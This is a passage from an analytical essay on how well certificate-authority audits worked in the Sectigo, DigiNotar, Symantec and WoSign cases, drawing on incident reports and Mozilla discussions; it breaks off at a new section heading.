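The critics seem to me to have the stronger case, particularly since other WebTrust auditors had qualified their opinions in 2018 over slow responses. Either those auditors applied a stricter standard than EY, or Sectigo's record looked better from the inside. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because EY had not published its tests. Sleevi therefore blamed EY more than Sectigo and argued for the detailed reports on controls that Mozilla has since decided to require. He also pointed out that WebTrust already had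 optional model reports in which an auditor could describe a problem, the affected control and the remedy, whether or not the problem changed the opinion.

Browser makers had few options besides accepting EY's opinion or no longer accepting its reports. Mozilla's *CA/Auditor Compliance* provides for public complaints about auditors who fail to detect or report problems, but Mozilla may close a complaint without a public reply, because some audit firms tightly control what their employees say in public forums. Thayer's entry on EY New York was closed without one, and he later added a line to it about the clean 2020 report from Belgium.

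### An opinion based on an incomplete list

A more basic problem came to light while people were arguing about EY's judgement, and Sectigo and EY described it in a joint letter dated 30 September 2020.

1. EY signed its reports on 2 July, and Sectigo received them the next day.
2. On 13 July, Sectigo told EY that some of its information was wrong. DigiCert (2020) had just disclosed that it had left CAs out of its Extended Validation audit reports, and this prompted Sectigo to check its own lists. It had sorted its CAs by the certificates it planned to issue from them, when it should have gone by what they could have issued.
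3. Sectigo sent a corrected list on 16 July. A week later, EY asked whether the CAs it had moved had issued any certificates.
4. On 19 August, Sectigo supplied the number of certificates that each CA had issued. EY noticed that the total was far larger than the population of certificates it had received during the audit.
5. EY told Sectigo on 27 August that it would have to sample and test again for all five reports. Sectigo sent full lists on 1 September.
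6. On 17 September, EY asked CPA Canada to suspend the one seal it had already approved.

EY had therefore drawn its original sample from an incomplete list and signed opinions that purportedly covered everything. Sectigo described the omission as a mistake, and nothing in the letter indicates that it was deliberate.

EY deserves some credit for comparing the two sets of figures. Under the definitions used here, it caught the fault, but only after signing, and only because Sectigo's other correction had led EY to ask for more data. Both sets came from Sectigo, whereas a count from the Certificate Transparency logs would have been independent.

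The people following the Bugzilla entry knew little of this at the time. On 2 August, Sectigo told them that it was still pressing its auditors and that the auditors were waiting for CPA Canada. But EY had been waiting for Sectigo's certificate numbers since 23 July. Sectigo later explained that it and EY had spent much of that time disagreeing about which CAs belonged in which report, until Mozilla gave them guidance.

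Matthias then found another discrepancy just by reading the reissued reports, though it was minor compared with the missing certificates. EY had used versions of the criteria that applied to audit periods beginning on or after 1 June 2019, but this period began on 1 April. He argued that this technically left two months uncovered, and said he had noticed the same thing in several other EY reports. Sectigo answered his question about the delay but not the one about the criteria.

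### What auditors and CAs settle in private

Some failures never reach a report. *Misissuance of certificates*, a message to the CA/Browser Forum's public list, calls this "ghost misissuance". Someone tells a CA privately about bad certificates, and the CA revokes them. The auditor's sample happens not to include any, and the CA, as far as the writer knew, had no duty to mention them. In other cases the auditor finds the bad certificates, the CA revokes them and rewrites its procedures, and the auditor then approves the CA.

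The writer's suggestion that auditors look more closely at revoked certificates seems sensible. A CA revokes certificates for many innocent reasons, such as a customer closing a website, but a batch revoked in one afternoon may well point to a fault, and an auditor could ask why the CA revoked each batch.

Counting published findings understates how useful audits are because it misses problems that CAs correct privately. If an ETSI assessor finds a broken control and the CA repairs it before the assessor issues a clean attestation, the audit has made users safer. The same is true when a WebTrust auditor warns managers about a weakness halfway through the year and they fix it.

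Deterrence is even harder to measure. A CA may start requiring a second person to approve risky orders because it expects an audit. If this works, its audit report will be clean, but so will the report of a CA that never had the problem or one whose auditor missed everything. It would help to compare audited CAs with similar unaudited ones, but browser makers have required audits for so long that hardly any unaudited CAs are left.

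## DigiNotar: a certified authority taken over by an intruder

In 2011, an intruder took over the certificate servers of the Dutch CA DigiNotar. The case is a better test of audits than Comodo's or Sectigo's because investigators later copied the disks of 265 DigiNotar systems. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) gave interim findings within a week of Prins's company, Fox-IT, starting work. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave a fuller account.

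DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It sold website certificates, qualified certificates for legally binding signatures, and certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's scheme. PKIoverheid supported services such as vehicle and land registration.

### From a public web server to the signing keys

1. On 17 June 2011, the intruder broke into two public web servers. Both ran an outdated version of DotNetNuke, a program for managing websites, with publicly known security holes.
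2. A configuration file on one of them contained the password to a database in the office network, and the firewall allowed the connection. The intruder used the database to run programs on the machine that hosted it.
3. By 1 July, the intruder had reached the part of the network that held the CA servers. These had no direct link to the internet, so the intruder passed remote-control traffic through machines already taken over.
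4. All the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's name and password opened all of them. The password was weak enough to find by automated guessing.
5. The intruder first tried to sign a certificate on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July.

DigiNotar kept the servers in a room that staff entered through a pair of interlocking doors, using a hand scan and a PIN. It kept its private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the keys. Staff activated each key with a smartcard and a PIN. For many of the CAs, the software regularly signed new lists of revoked certificates without anyone present, so those keys must have been active. An intruder who controlled the CA server could therefore get the HSM to sign other things with them, without entering the room or copying a key. DigiNotar had no record of when staff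 had used the cards, though it said that one card had stayed in a vault throughout.

### Why 531 is a minimum

The logs show that the intruder issued 531 certificates on two of the eight CA servers. Of these, 344 were in the names of websites, including Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA and Mozilla's site for browser add-ons. The other 187 had names such as "Thawte Root CA", but none of the certificates that Fox-IT recovered could be used to issue others.

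Fox-IT could not say how many more false certificates there were. The CA servers stored their own logs, and the intruder, who had administrator rights, had deleted or altered database records. On the server for qualified and government certificates, where the interim report had found no sign of deleted entries, someone, presumably the intruder, switched off logging for about eight hours on 2 July. Investigators also found 236 serial numbers across four servers that matched no known certificate, although software errors may explain some. The investigators had picked out the 531 by their conspicuous names, so they would probably have overlooked a false certificate for an obscure Dutch company.

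The serial number of the certificate used in the later attack survived only in a deleted file that Fox-IT recovered, so an auditor sampling DigiNotar's database that August could not have selected it. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected CAs, including those apparently issued before the break-in, because the intruder could have backdated them.

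### Who noticed and whom DigiNotar told

DigiNotar had a daily automatic check that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the check had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it showed a mismatch, and they found the first false certificates, issued nine days earlier. DigiNotar revoked 128 at once, 129 two days later and 75 on 27 July. The total, 332, matches the number of false certificates that Fox-IT later found in the databases, so DigiNotar had apparently revoked only the ones it had records of.

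On 27 July, the security firm that regularly tested DigiNotar's systems told the company that hackers had obtained administrator rights on two CA servers. The next day, DigiNotar found that someone in Iran had checked the status of a false certificate. Its staff nevertheless believed they had contained the incident, and the company did not tell its customers or the authorities.

On 4 August, a mass attack began with one of the certificates that DigiNotar had not revoked, which was valid for every address ending in google.com. The attackers probably sent people in Iran to an impostor site by planting false entries in the servers that translate website names into network addresses. Before accepting a certificate, many browsers check the CA's status server to see whether it has been revoked. Under the standard of the time, the server normally returned "good" even when it had no record of the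 certificate. DigiNotar's server returned that status 654,313 times, to 298,140 network addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. These figures give only a rough idea of the number of victims, since people share addresses and some browsers skip the check. The attackers could have read the victims' email and used it to reset their passwords on other sites.

Google had built an extra check for its own certificates into Chrome. The check failed for an Iranian Gmail user, who described the warning on a Google support forum on 28 August. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar. DigiNotar revoked the false Google certificate on the evening of 29 August, 41 days after it found the first false certificates. If it had told browser makers on 27 July, they would have had a week to block its certificates before the mass attack.

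So DigiNotar's own staff discovered the fraud first, and a member of the public made it known. The audits played no part.

### How browsers and the Dutch state responded

Chrome blocked the known false certificates on 31 August. The next day, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar set its status server to return "revoked" for any certificate missing from its records. On 3 September, the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. The state also took over the company's operations, and the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer (2011), the lower house of parliament, that public bodies would replace DigiNotar's certificates with other suppliers'. This took time because the government depended on DigiNotar's certificates. Fox-IT could not copy two of DigiNotar's machines because the tax and customs service needed them running.

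DigiNotar reported the break-in to the police only on 5 September. The trade publication Computable wrote that the government was looking into whether it could hold the company liable for negligence. The telecoms regulator OPTA, which supervised providers of qualified certificates, ended DigiNotar's registration from noon on 14 September (*Besluit beëindiging registratie certificatiedienstverlener*, 2011). Less than a week later, a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt. OPTA rejected an objection to its decision, and the Rotterdam district court accepted Fox-IT's interim report as a basis for the decision (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2013).

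*Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, blamed much of the harm on DigiNotar's silence about the breach. It also said that browser makers could not as easily have stopped trusting Comodo, which had about a quarter of the market and had suffered a similar attack in March 2011, and that some people might consider a CA of that size too big to fail.

### The audits DigiNotar held

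The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had audited DigiNotar under both schemes.

*Independent Auditors' Report* (De Bruijn, 2008), signed for PwC's advisory company on 17 December 2008, gave a WebTrust opinion on DigiNotar's Extended Validation certificates for the period from 14 May 2007 to 17 November 2008. PwC qualified the opinion because the certificates lacked a field for the type of business, but otherwise accepted the managers' claim that they had effective controls to protect their keys and certificates. The opinion was more than two years old when the intruder arrived, so it was not evidence about DigiNotar's security in 2011.

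The second document, a certificate of conformity, was current. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) issued it through its certification company on 1 November 2010, and it was valid for three years, with yearly surveillance audits. It certified that DigiNotar's management system met two ETSI standards, TS 101 456 for qualified certificates and TS 102 042 for other certificates, including Extended Validation. It covered services including the registration, generation and revocation of certificates.

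The certificate of conformity probably did not cover DigiNotar's ordinary website certificates. It lists the policy codes of the certificates in scope, and the list doesn't include the codes that DigiNotar (2007) gave for ordinary website certificates in its practice statement, though the company may have changed its codes by 2010. Mozilla nevertheless relied on this one document in its spreadsheet of CAs for both DigiNotar's general audit and its Extended Validation audit.

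This gap in scope explains little of the failure. DigiNotar ran its Extended Validation CA, which the intruder used to issue 98 false certificates, on the same server as the CA that signed the Google certificate. The server for qualified certificates, which were plainly in scope, was in the same Windows domain.

PwC is also very unlikely to have misunderstood the standard, because both it and DigiNotar belonged to the working group that wrote the Dutch guidance on TS 101 456, according to ECP.NL's *TTP.NL Guidance Report*. That alone doesn't suggest collusion, since KPMG and the telecoms company KPN were members too. *Register of TTP.NL certificates* (Verheul, 2008) notes that the Dutch Accreditation Council supervised certifiers such as PwC.

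### What the auditor could have found

The intruder broke in about seven months after PwC issued the certificate, and the first surveillance audit was probably not due until the autumn. DigiNotar and the Gmail user had exposed the break-in by then, so PwC neither caught nor missed it. However, PwC may have missed some of the weaknesses that let the intruder in, because some were probably there in 2010.

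A reader's comment in Computable (2011) compared five of Fox-IT's findings with TS 101 456. The commenter thought that all five breached the standard and that the yearly audit should have found them, but declined to accuse the auditor, PwC, because DigiNotar was responsible for complying. According to DShield's *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*, the regulator, OPTA, concluded that DigiNotar fell short of the standard on "quite a few points" and had also broken Dutch law.

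If the commenter read the standard correctly, the main weaknesses fall out as follows.

| What Fox-IT found | Judgement | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched public web servers | Possibly missed | The software may have become outdated after the audit |
| One Windows domain for all CA servers | Probably missed | DigiNotar may have changed its set-up |
| Weak administrator password | Possibly missed | Staff may have changed the password since the audit |
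| CA servers reachable from the administrators' network | Probably missed | Later firewall exceptions may have opened the route |
| No antivirus on the servers examined | Probably missed | DigiNotar may have removed it |
| CA logs kept on the CA servers | Probably missed | Few |

The web servers were probably within the audit's scope, because customers used them to apply for certificates and the certificate of conformity covered registration. There is also some evidence that DigiNotar had neglected them for years. The security company F-Secure reported signs that someone had broken into DigiNotar's website as early as May 2009. Fox-IT had not yet investigated this when it wrote its interim report, but thought DigiNotar had probably copied the hackers' traces to the new web server it installed in August 2011. If so, the traces were there throughout PwC's certification audit.

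An auditor who relied on documents and a tour of the premises might have been impressed. Hoogstraaten and colleagues wrote that the planned layout of the network's security zones followed best practice. But the firewall had 156 rules, many of them exceptions that let traffic pass between zones. To discover this, the auditor would have had to read the rules or try to reach a CA server from elsewhere in the building. Checking a CA server for antivirus software would have taken a few minutes.

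The commenter's reading may be too strict. If the standard only told CAs to keep their systems secure, without saying how quickly to install patches or how strong passwords should be, then "not asked" would be a fairer verdict on those two weaknesses. The CA/Browser Forum later adopted detailed network security rules, which suggests that its members thought the old criteria were too vague. Vague criteria are a weaker excuse for the missing antivirus software and the shared domain.

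### Whether to keep accepting PwC's reports

Schultze asked on Mozilla's mailing list on 15 September 2011 (*DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*) whether PwC would have to explain its opinion on DigiNotar's controls, and whether Mozilla would continue to accept PwC's audits. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla answered the second question "TBD".

Jean-Marc Desperrier first wanted to know whether the criteria had allowed such weaknesses, DigiNotar had hidden them from PwC, or PwC had done a bad job. He thought it would make sense to drop PwC only if the firm was at fault.

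Ian G, who said he had worked as an auditor, doubted that Mozilla could find out. He predicted that PwC would say its tests had been reasonable and the threat had changed, and that outsiders could not prove otherwise. He thought another audit firm would have an interest in protecting the industry. He saw merit in dropping PwC because he thought Mozilla had no other credible response. Lucas Adamski suggested a fixed scale of penalties. Mozilla would refuse an auditor's reports for six months after the first break-in at a CA that auditor had passed, for a year after the second, and permanently after the third.

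Adamski's scale would give auditors a strong reason to look harder, but it would punish a careful auditor whose client was attacked through a new flaw as severely as one who never logged on to a server. Desperrier's approach was better, and Ian G was probably too pessimistic about it. Bernd Kirsig of the German CA TC TrustCenter told the list that his company's ETSI auditors gave it reports of 50 to 80 pages. PwC had presumably written a similar report about DigiNotar, and Mozilla could have insisted on seeing it before deciding about PwC. Even if PwC's tests were hard to judge, the report might have shown whether anyone had tested the firewall. Schultze and Desperrier both favoured requiring more disclosure of this kind.

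Florian Weimer proposed avoiding the problem by making CAs publish every certificate they issued, so that website owners could look for false ones themselves. Eddy Nigg of the CA StartCom expected CAs to refuse to reveal their customers, but Certificate Transparency later put much the same idea into practice. The thread ended on 26 September with no reply from PwC and no decision from Mozilla.

The Dutch authorities had better access. OPTA's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* records that on 31 August 2011 the regulator demanded PwC's latest audit report. But OPTA supervised only qualified certificates, and its decision concerned DigiNotar's registration, not PwC's work. The government told the Tweede Kamer that OPTA would consult PwC and KPMG, as accredited auditors, on how audits could contribute more, so it did not treat PwC as disqualified.

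The government also commissioned reviews of its own role. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, by the state's internal audit service (Rijksauditdienst), found that the public bodies involved had relied on the accredited auditor and had no clear criteria for their own supervision. A study by the consultancy Logica, which the government described to the Tweede Kamer, examined whether the standards were still adequate. ENISA had already suggested that audit schemes might need revising, because DigiNotar had passed yearly audits while lacking basic protections.

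## Symantec: issuance delegated to partners under separate audits

DigiNotar was one company, certified by one firm. Symantec was much larger, and it let other companies approve certificates on its behalf, provided each had its own audit. It entered the business in 2010 by buying VeriSign's certificate arm, and in 2017 it claimed to secure more than 80% of the world's online commerce. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists Symantec's failures and its response to each. Symantec confirmed that the information was accurate, so the facts are less disputed than in most such cases.

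### How four partners could cause issuance

By 2014, Symantec had reduced the number of registration authorities that could approve its website certificates to four: CrossCert in South Korea, Certisign in Brazil, Certsuperior in Mexico, and Certisur. A company in Seoul, for example, could order a certificate through CrossCert.

1. CrossCert's staff checked that the applicant controlled the domain and was the company it claimed to be, partly by telephone.
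2. Symantec's software screened the order. It blocked some faults outright, such as an obsolete algorithm or too long a lifetime. It merely flagged others, such as the word "test" or the name of a famous brand, and CrossCert's own people could clear the flag.
3. CrossCert approved the order, and Symantec's systems signed the certificate with Symantec's key.

Nothing in the certificate showed that CrossCert had been involved. The signing key never left Symantec, but CrossCert decided what it signed.

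Symantec remained fully responsible for its partners' work. It trained their staff, gave them yearly exams and rescanned each day's certificates for technical errors. But it relied on each partner's WebTrust audit to find out whether the partner actually checked its applicants. Symantec's own auditor, KPMG, was supposed to review how Symantec handled the partners' audit reports, and browser makers received KPMG's opinion.

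Symantec also had a programme called GeoRoot, in which customers ran intermediate CAs on their own premises under one of Symantec's roots. The members were Google, Apple, Intel, the insurer Aetna and the bank UniCredit. They held their own signing keys, so Symantec had even less control over them than over its four partners. As with the partners, the main safeguard was a separate audit of each customer.

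### The test certificates of 2015

The first big failure was Symantec's own. In September 2015, Google told Symantec about a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates covering five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Google (2015) then found several more, using only the Certificate Transparency logs and "a few minutes of work". On 12 October, Symantec announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered, bringing the total to 2,645. It found six more in March 2016.

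Some of Symantec's software testers had an old tool that let them obtain certificates without review. Staff who were supposed to check applicants also skipped steps when the request came from a colleague. Most of the certificates for unregistered domains broke the rules only because Symantec kept its old practice after the Baseline Requirements changed in April 2014. Symantec dismissed three employees. No one is known to have used any of the certificates in an attack, although Symantec's staff could have obtained the private keys.

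Symantec issued the first test certificate for somebody else's domain in January 2009, so several annual audits had missed the practice. A sample of customers' orders was unlikely to include one of the 187 test certificates for registered domains, which Symantec had issued over more than six years. But the WebTrust criteria also cover who has access to a CA's systems, and an auditor who asked which employees could get a certificate without review might well have found the testers' tool, which dated from 2006.

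### What Symantec's own audits flagged

KPMG's reports for the year to 30 November 2015 were far from clean. The managers' claims named a series of breaches, and KPMG's qualified opinions (which accept the claims except for named faults) repeated them. The faults included the following:

- test certificates for domains that Symantec didn't control
- certificates for internal server names, issued after the rules had banned them
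- unauthorised employees who could issue certificates
- missing or unacceptable audit reports for three of the five GeoRoot customers
- failures to keep physical security records, to review system logs and to renew staff background checks.

Google had already exposed the test certificates, so KPMG did not discover them, but it probably did catch the problems with records, logs and background checks. Symantec told Mozilla that it had identified the record and log problems in January 2016 and the background check problem in February, after the audited year had ended, when KPMG would normally have been doing its tests. Symantec also said it had edited the draft reports to add its managers' responses to "issues identified during the audit". These lapses show up in dated records, as do the slow replies to complaints that auditors reported in 2018.

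The warning about GeoRoot was more important. In its report on the GeoTrust roots, which Symantec was later asked to explain, KPMG noted that two customers had supplied no audit report in time, that a third had supplied the wrong kind, and that Symantec had done no reviews of its own to compensate. The previous year's report had contained a similar qualification, so browser makers had two years' notice that organisations able to issue certificates for any website had no proper audit.

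UniCredit, which issued from a Symantec intermediate, kept issuing certificates that lacked required fields, and its own practice statement described one of those fields as optional. When Mozilla surveyed CAs in March 2016, Symantec claimed to have disclosed all its intermediates with their audits, but that was not true of UniCredit's. In July, UniCredit produced an assessment that did not meet WebTrust's standards, and Symantec told it to stop issuing. UniCredit issued another certificate in October, and Symantec revoked the intermediate on 18 October 2016.

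Mozilla had not objected when it received the qualified reports, so Gervase Markham, who ran Mozilla's investigation, thought it unreasonable to punish Symantec merely because the qualifications existed. Mozilla also acknowledged that Symantec had kept it somewhat informed about GeoRoot, and that at least one other root program had apparently pressed Symantec harder. Browser makers could read KPMG's warning, but Mozilla did not act on it for over a year.

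Symantec divided its next audit year in two. The reports for the first six and a half months repeated most of the old qualifications, while those for the rest of the year were mostly clean. Mozilla guessed that Symantec had done this to avoid a qualified report for the whole of 2016. Symantec said it had needed until June to finish some of the repairs. Both explanations may be true. The split helped readers by showing roughly when the faults had ended.

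### CrossCert's 127 certificates

On 19 January 2017, an outside researcher, Andrew Ayer, published a list of suspicious certificates issued under Symantec's roots. In its first report a week later, Symantec (2017) attributed all 127 to CrossCert. Of these, 93 were trial certificates from a new service that let customers check whether their devices trusted Symantec's root before they bought more. CrossCert had put the word "test" where the customer's name should have been. Twelve were for CrossCert's internal testing, and some of these used domains that neither CrossCert nor Symantec owned. Another 21 had expired and dated from 2010 to 2012. The last was for the unregistered domain dev119money.com, because someone had left out the dot in dev.119money.com, a subdomain of the customer's domain.

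Symantec's software had flagged nearly all the recent orders because they contained the word "test". CrossCert's managers cleared the flags without consulting Symantec. When asked, Symantec said it never reviewed the log of cleared flags. A weekly review would have shown the managers repeatedly clearing "test" flags from October onwards.

Symantec cut off CrossCert's access on the evening of Ayer's post and revoked the 31 trial certificates that were still valid the next morning.

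### How the chain of audits failed

CrossCert had an audit, as Symantec required, and its latest report was clean. The failure took six steps.

1. **CrossCert chose what its auditor would examine.** It gave EY's Korean office a list of three Symantec intermediates. An outsider who checked 114 of the test certificates found that 15 had come from two other intermediates. The Korean office first said that CrossCert had not disclosed its full list. It later said that CrossCert had disclosed everything but had cut the number of intermediates to be sampled in order to save money.
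2. **The auditor took a small sample.** It tested 25 of the certificates that CrossCert had issued in the year. Symantec later re-examined CrossCert's active certificates and found errors in 2.4% of them. If the same share was wrong in the audited year, a random sample of 25 had about a 45% chance of containing even one.
3. **The auditor gave a clean opinion.** Ernst & Young's *Report of the Independent Accountant*, dated 21 November 2016, accepted the claim that CrossCert had effective controls to make sure it "properly authenticated" customers' details between July 2015 and June 2016.
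4. **Symantec accepted the report.** It looked for adverse findings and saw none. It did not compare the intermediates in the report with those it had authorised CrossCert to use, and noticed the mismatch only in 2017.
5. **KPMG checked the paperwork.** It looked at whether Symantec had received the partners' reports, what opinions they gave and what Symantec planned to do about any problems. Even so, some of the required reports did not exist, and Symantec admitted that it and KPMG "failed to note that we were missing some of the required audits".
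6. **KPMG's opinion left the partners out.** None of Symantec's reports for 2016 contained a qualification about the partners or GeoRoot. Symantec (2017) explained to Mozilla on 15 May that KPMG's opinion did not cover the results of other firms' audits, only how Symantec requested and followed up on them. Symantec had described the problems in covering letters to browser makers.

Symantec argued that no audit could have caught the 127 certificates, because they all dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016 and the last audit covered the year to 30 June 2016. This is correct for that audit. CrossCert issued the first of the recent batch on 14 July, two weeks after the audited year ended, so those certificates were out of scope. By the time the auditor signed its report in November, CrossCert had been issuing trial certificates for a month.

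CrossCert had also kept such incomplete records of its telephone checks that Symantec could not confirm CrossCert had made the checks, and Symantec decided to recheck the holders of all 10,603 active CrossCert certificates. Certificates could last up to 39 months, so many of these probably dated from the audited year. If so, the auditor's Korean office missed the poor records, which auditors are trained to look for.

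Symantec (2017) announced on 12 February that it would no longer accept audits from EY's Korean office and would end the partner programme, but Certsuperior, Certisign and Certisur did not approve their last certificates until April.

KPMG had meanwhile scanned CrossCert's certificates for signs of mis-issuance and picked out 12 suspicious ones. Such a scan costs little and covers every certificate, including those from intermediates that a partner would rather leave out, and KPMG could have run one in any earlier year.

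### The other three partners

The other partners' audits were no better, and in some respects worse. The table lists the defects in those audits alongside the results of Symantec's review of the partners' active certificates, as of April 2017.

| Partner | Problem with its audits | Active certificates | Reviewed so far | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCert | Reduced scope; no Baseline Requirements audit before its last one | 10,603 | 8,459 | 200 (2.4%) |
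| Certsuperior | Unlicensed auditor until 2016, then serious faults | 4,430 | 4,316 | 228 (5.3%) |
| Certisign | Contradictory dates, outdated criteria, 2016 report overdue | 13,521 | 8,685 | 34 (0.4%) |
| Certisur | Never had a Baseline Requirements audit | 2,935 | 1,550 | 12 (0.8%) |

Certsuperior is the clearest case of an audit that worked and a reader who did too little. Its early reports came from a firm without a WebTrust licence. SMART IT's *Auditor’s Report* covers the year to September 2015 and is addressed to Symantec as well as Certsuperior, yet Symantec's compliance staff noticed the missing licence only in 2016. Deloitte's Mexican firm then took over and found a long list of faults:

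- Certsuperior's published practice statement was illegible.
- People without the proper role could get at requests awaiting checks.
- The computers used for checking applicants were on the same network as everything else.
- Security scans had covered only the public website, and the people who ran them lacked technical skill and independence.

Symantec gave Certsuperior 90 days to fix the problems. Deloitte (2016) confirmed in December, after interviews and walkthroughs, that Certsuperior had acted on the gaps identified in May. Symantec then considered the matter closed. It did not tell Mozilla about the qualified report, because it assumed its own audit would have mentioned the faults if they had persisted. It also did not check the certificates that Certsuperior had approved while its controls were broken. When it did in 2017, about one in 19 had an error.

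Most of the errors seem to have been small, such as misspelled company names, the old name for Mexico City, and missing documents. Symantec had not reported any certificate held by an impostor. But for Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur, it judged the checks largely from the partners' own records, which Mozilla thought might be unreliable. It would therefore have missed a telephone call that a partner had recorded but never made.

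Symantec found Certisign's reports hard to use. In a letter from EY's Brazilian office, the introduction covered 2014 but the conclusion covered both 2014 and 2015. Symantec asked several times for a correction and eventually decided to refuse that office's audits as well. Kurt, a participant on Mozilla's mailing list, called this a worrying trend because Mozilla had already stopped accepting audits from EY in Hong Kong.

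All four partners were also technically able to issue Extended Validation certificates, without having the stricter audit required. Certsuperior and Certisur did the checks for 27 such certificates. CrossCert issued one that broke the rules while trying to diagnose a customer's technical problem. Symantec discovered this itself and rechecked Certsuperior's and Certisur's customers, but did not report any of it to Mozilla as mis-issuance.

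Mozilla concluded that only luck had kept CrossCert's behaviour from spreading to the other partners. It said Symantec's claim to have overseen them through audits "rings fairly hollow". This seems right, because although Symantec could reasonably have relied on a competent audit of the right systems against the right criteria, it accepted nearly any document with "WebTrust" on it as proof of such an audit.

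### Was distrust proportionate?

Google responded on 23 March 2017 by proposing that Chrome gradually shorten how long it accepted Symantec's existing certificates, limit the lifetime of new ones, and stop giving special treatment to Symantec's Extended Validation certificates.

Mozilla's own assessment, *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps* (Markham, 2017), rated six of the issues as major. Five of the six concerned certificates that organisations other than Symantec had issued or approved. These included CrossCert, UniCredit, the audits of the two programmes, and a signature that Symantec had given to a US government CA. That signature made browsers trust every certificate in a large federal network, parts of which had no audit. Symantec had provided such signatures since 2009 and apparently did not realise their effect until Eric Mill pointed it out in February 2016.

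Markham had dropped another issue for lack of evidence, but Sleevi read Symantec's newest audit reports and persuaded him to reopen it. Two intermediates that Firefox trusted for websites had never had a Baseline Requirements audit, because Symantec had chosen their audits according to how it intended to use them. Symantec agreed in May to revoke both. Sectigo made a similar mistake three years later.

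Symantec argued against Google's plan on 26 April. It said some customers had built devices and mobile apps that accepted only certificates from a particular Symantec root, and would have to rewrite the software to switch. Others used its certificates throughout their internal networks and had no list of where. Large organisations told Symantec that planning a move could take months or years. Symantec said the debate had underestimated the disruption because these customers rarely let their staff comment in public. It also said that, as far as it knew, the mis-issued certificates had harmed no one.

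Symantec offered more checking in place of Google's plan. Outside auditors would examine all its active Extended Validation certificates and all the work it had done to review the partners' certificates. It would have WebTrust audits every quarter until it had four clean ones in a row. It would also hire a firm to attack its systems as an intruder would.

Alex Gaynor, who worked for Mozilla but was speaking for himself, found part of this puzzling. Google had not proposed to remove Symantec's roots, so a device that required a Symantec root could use a newer certificate from the same root. Another participant thought Google had been too lenient, because nobody, perhaps not even Symantec, knew everything that had been signed under the old roots, and more audits would not change that. This participant wanted browsers to distrust the old roots entirely on a fixed timetable while Symantec started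 over with new ones. Richard Wang of WoSign, a Chinese CA that browsers had already begun to distrust, sided with Symantec and described the trouble and expense that replacing certificates had caused his own customers.

Symantec's strongest argument, which was about cost, was a good reason to give customers time but a much weaker reason to keep trusting its certificates. If browser makers accept that a CA has too many customers to be distrusted, its audits no longer matter much, whatever they find. The lack of known victims also counts for less than it seems to, because Symantec failed at first to account fully for its own test certificates, and for years could not do so for its partners' work.

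Checking every certificate from the partners would have been useful because it would have avoided relying on a sample of 25. But quarterly WebTrust audits would have repeated a method that had missed the testers' tool, and KPMG's annual reports had already shown that even a qualified opinion might have no consequences.

### The sale and the staged distrust

The browser makers eventually agreed on a plan closer to the stricter proposal. Symantec had until 1 December 2017 to hand its certificate issuance to a CA run by another organisation, and browsers would then phase out the old roots. In August 2017 Symantec agreed to sell its certificate operations to DigiCert, and the sale closed at the end of October.

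Mozilla planned to phase out trust in Symantec certificates in Firefox in three stages. From January 2018, the browser would warn website developers about any Symantec certificate issued before 1 June 2016. From May, visitors to sites that still used one would see an error page. In October, Mozilla would distrust the old roots, with some exceptions.

The cut-off of 1 June 2016 was the date from which Google had required Symantec to put all new certificates in public logs. Outsiders could search the later certificates, but for the earlier ones they often had to rely on Symantec, its partners and their auditors. Sites with the later certificates therefore had until October 2018 to replace them, about 19 months after Google's first proposal.

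## WoSign, StartCom and the competence and independence of auditors

Browser makers phased out Symantec's certificates by issue date, which works only if a CA dates its certificates honestly. The Chinese CA WoSign had falsified the dates on some of its certificates.

WoSign said in its application to Mozilla that it had started in 2006 as a CA under Comodo, had issued certificates under its own root since 2011, and had passed a WebTrust audit by Ernst & Young (EY) for 2012. According to Google (2016), the code-hosting site GitHub reported on 17 August 2016 that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. Google, Mozilla and outside volunteers investigated in public. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists 13 confirmed or suspected problems.

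### Two flaws that the annual audit did not mention

WoSign issued free certificates, and its software automatically checked that applicants controlled their domains. From January to April 2015, an applicant could pass the check by answering on any port (a numbered channel on a server). Ordinary users can open the high-numbered ports on a shared machine, so anyone with an account on one could get a certificate for its address, as a researcher did with a university's server.

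In June 2015, Stephen Schrauger found a worse flaw. After the software had checked one domain, an applicant could add any other domain to the order. Schrauger, who controlled only his own page under github.com, obtained a certificate for github.com itself. WoSign's staff noticed the next day, because the name was on a list of high-value domains, and revoked the certificate. But they treated it as an odd case and did not investigate further. An unrelated software update fixed the flaw on 10 August.

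WoSign later counted 72 certificates issued through the port flaw and 33 issued through the faulty handling of domains. The count of 72 is doubtful because WoSign's software had not recorded which port each applicant used.

Neither flaw appeared in WoSign's next audit against the Baseline Requirements, as SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* also notes. WoSign said the problem was "too technical" for most auditors to find. Mozilla replied that a CA has to disclose such problems to its auditor. WoSign knew this, because it had told its auditor about other, technical faults, including 392 certificates with duplicate serial numbers, and those did appear in the report. It had not told the auditor about the two flaws that let strangers get certificates for other people's websites.

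The port flaw was mostly outside what the auditor was asked to check, because the Baseline Requirements of the time didn't restrict ports. The audit missed the added-domain flaw, although a sample was unlikely to include one of the 33 certificates. An auditor who had asked why WoSign revoked a certificate for github.com one day after issuing it would probably have found the flaw.

### How outsiders proved the backdating

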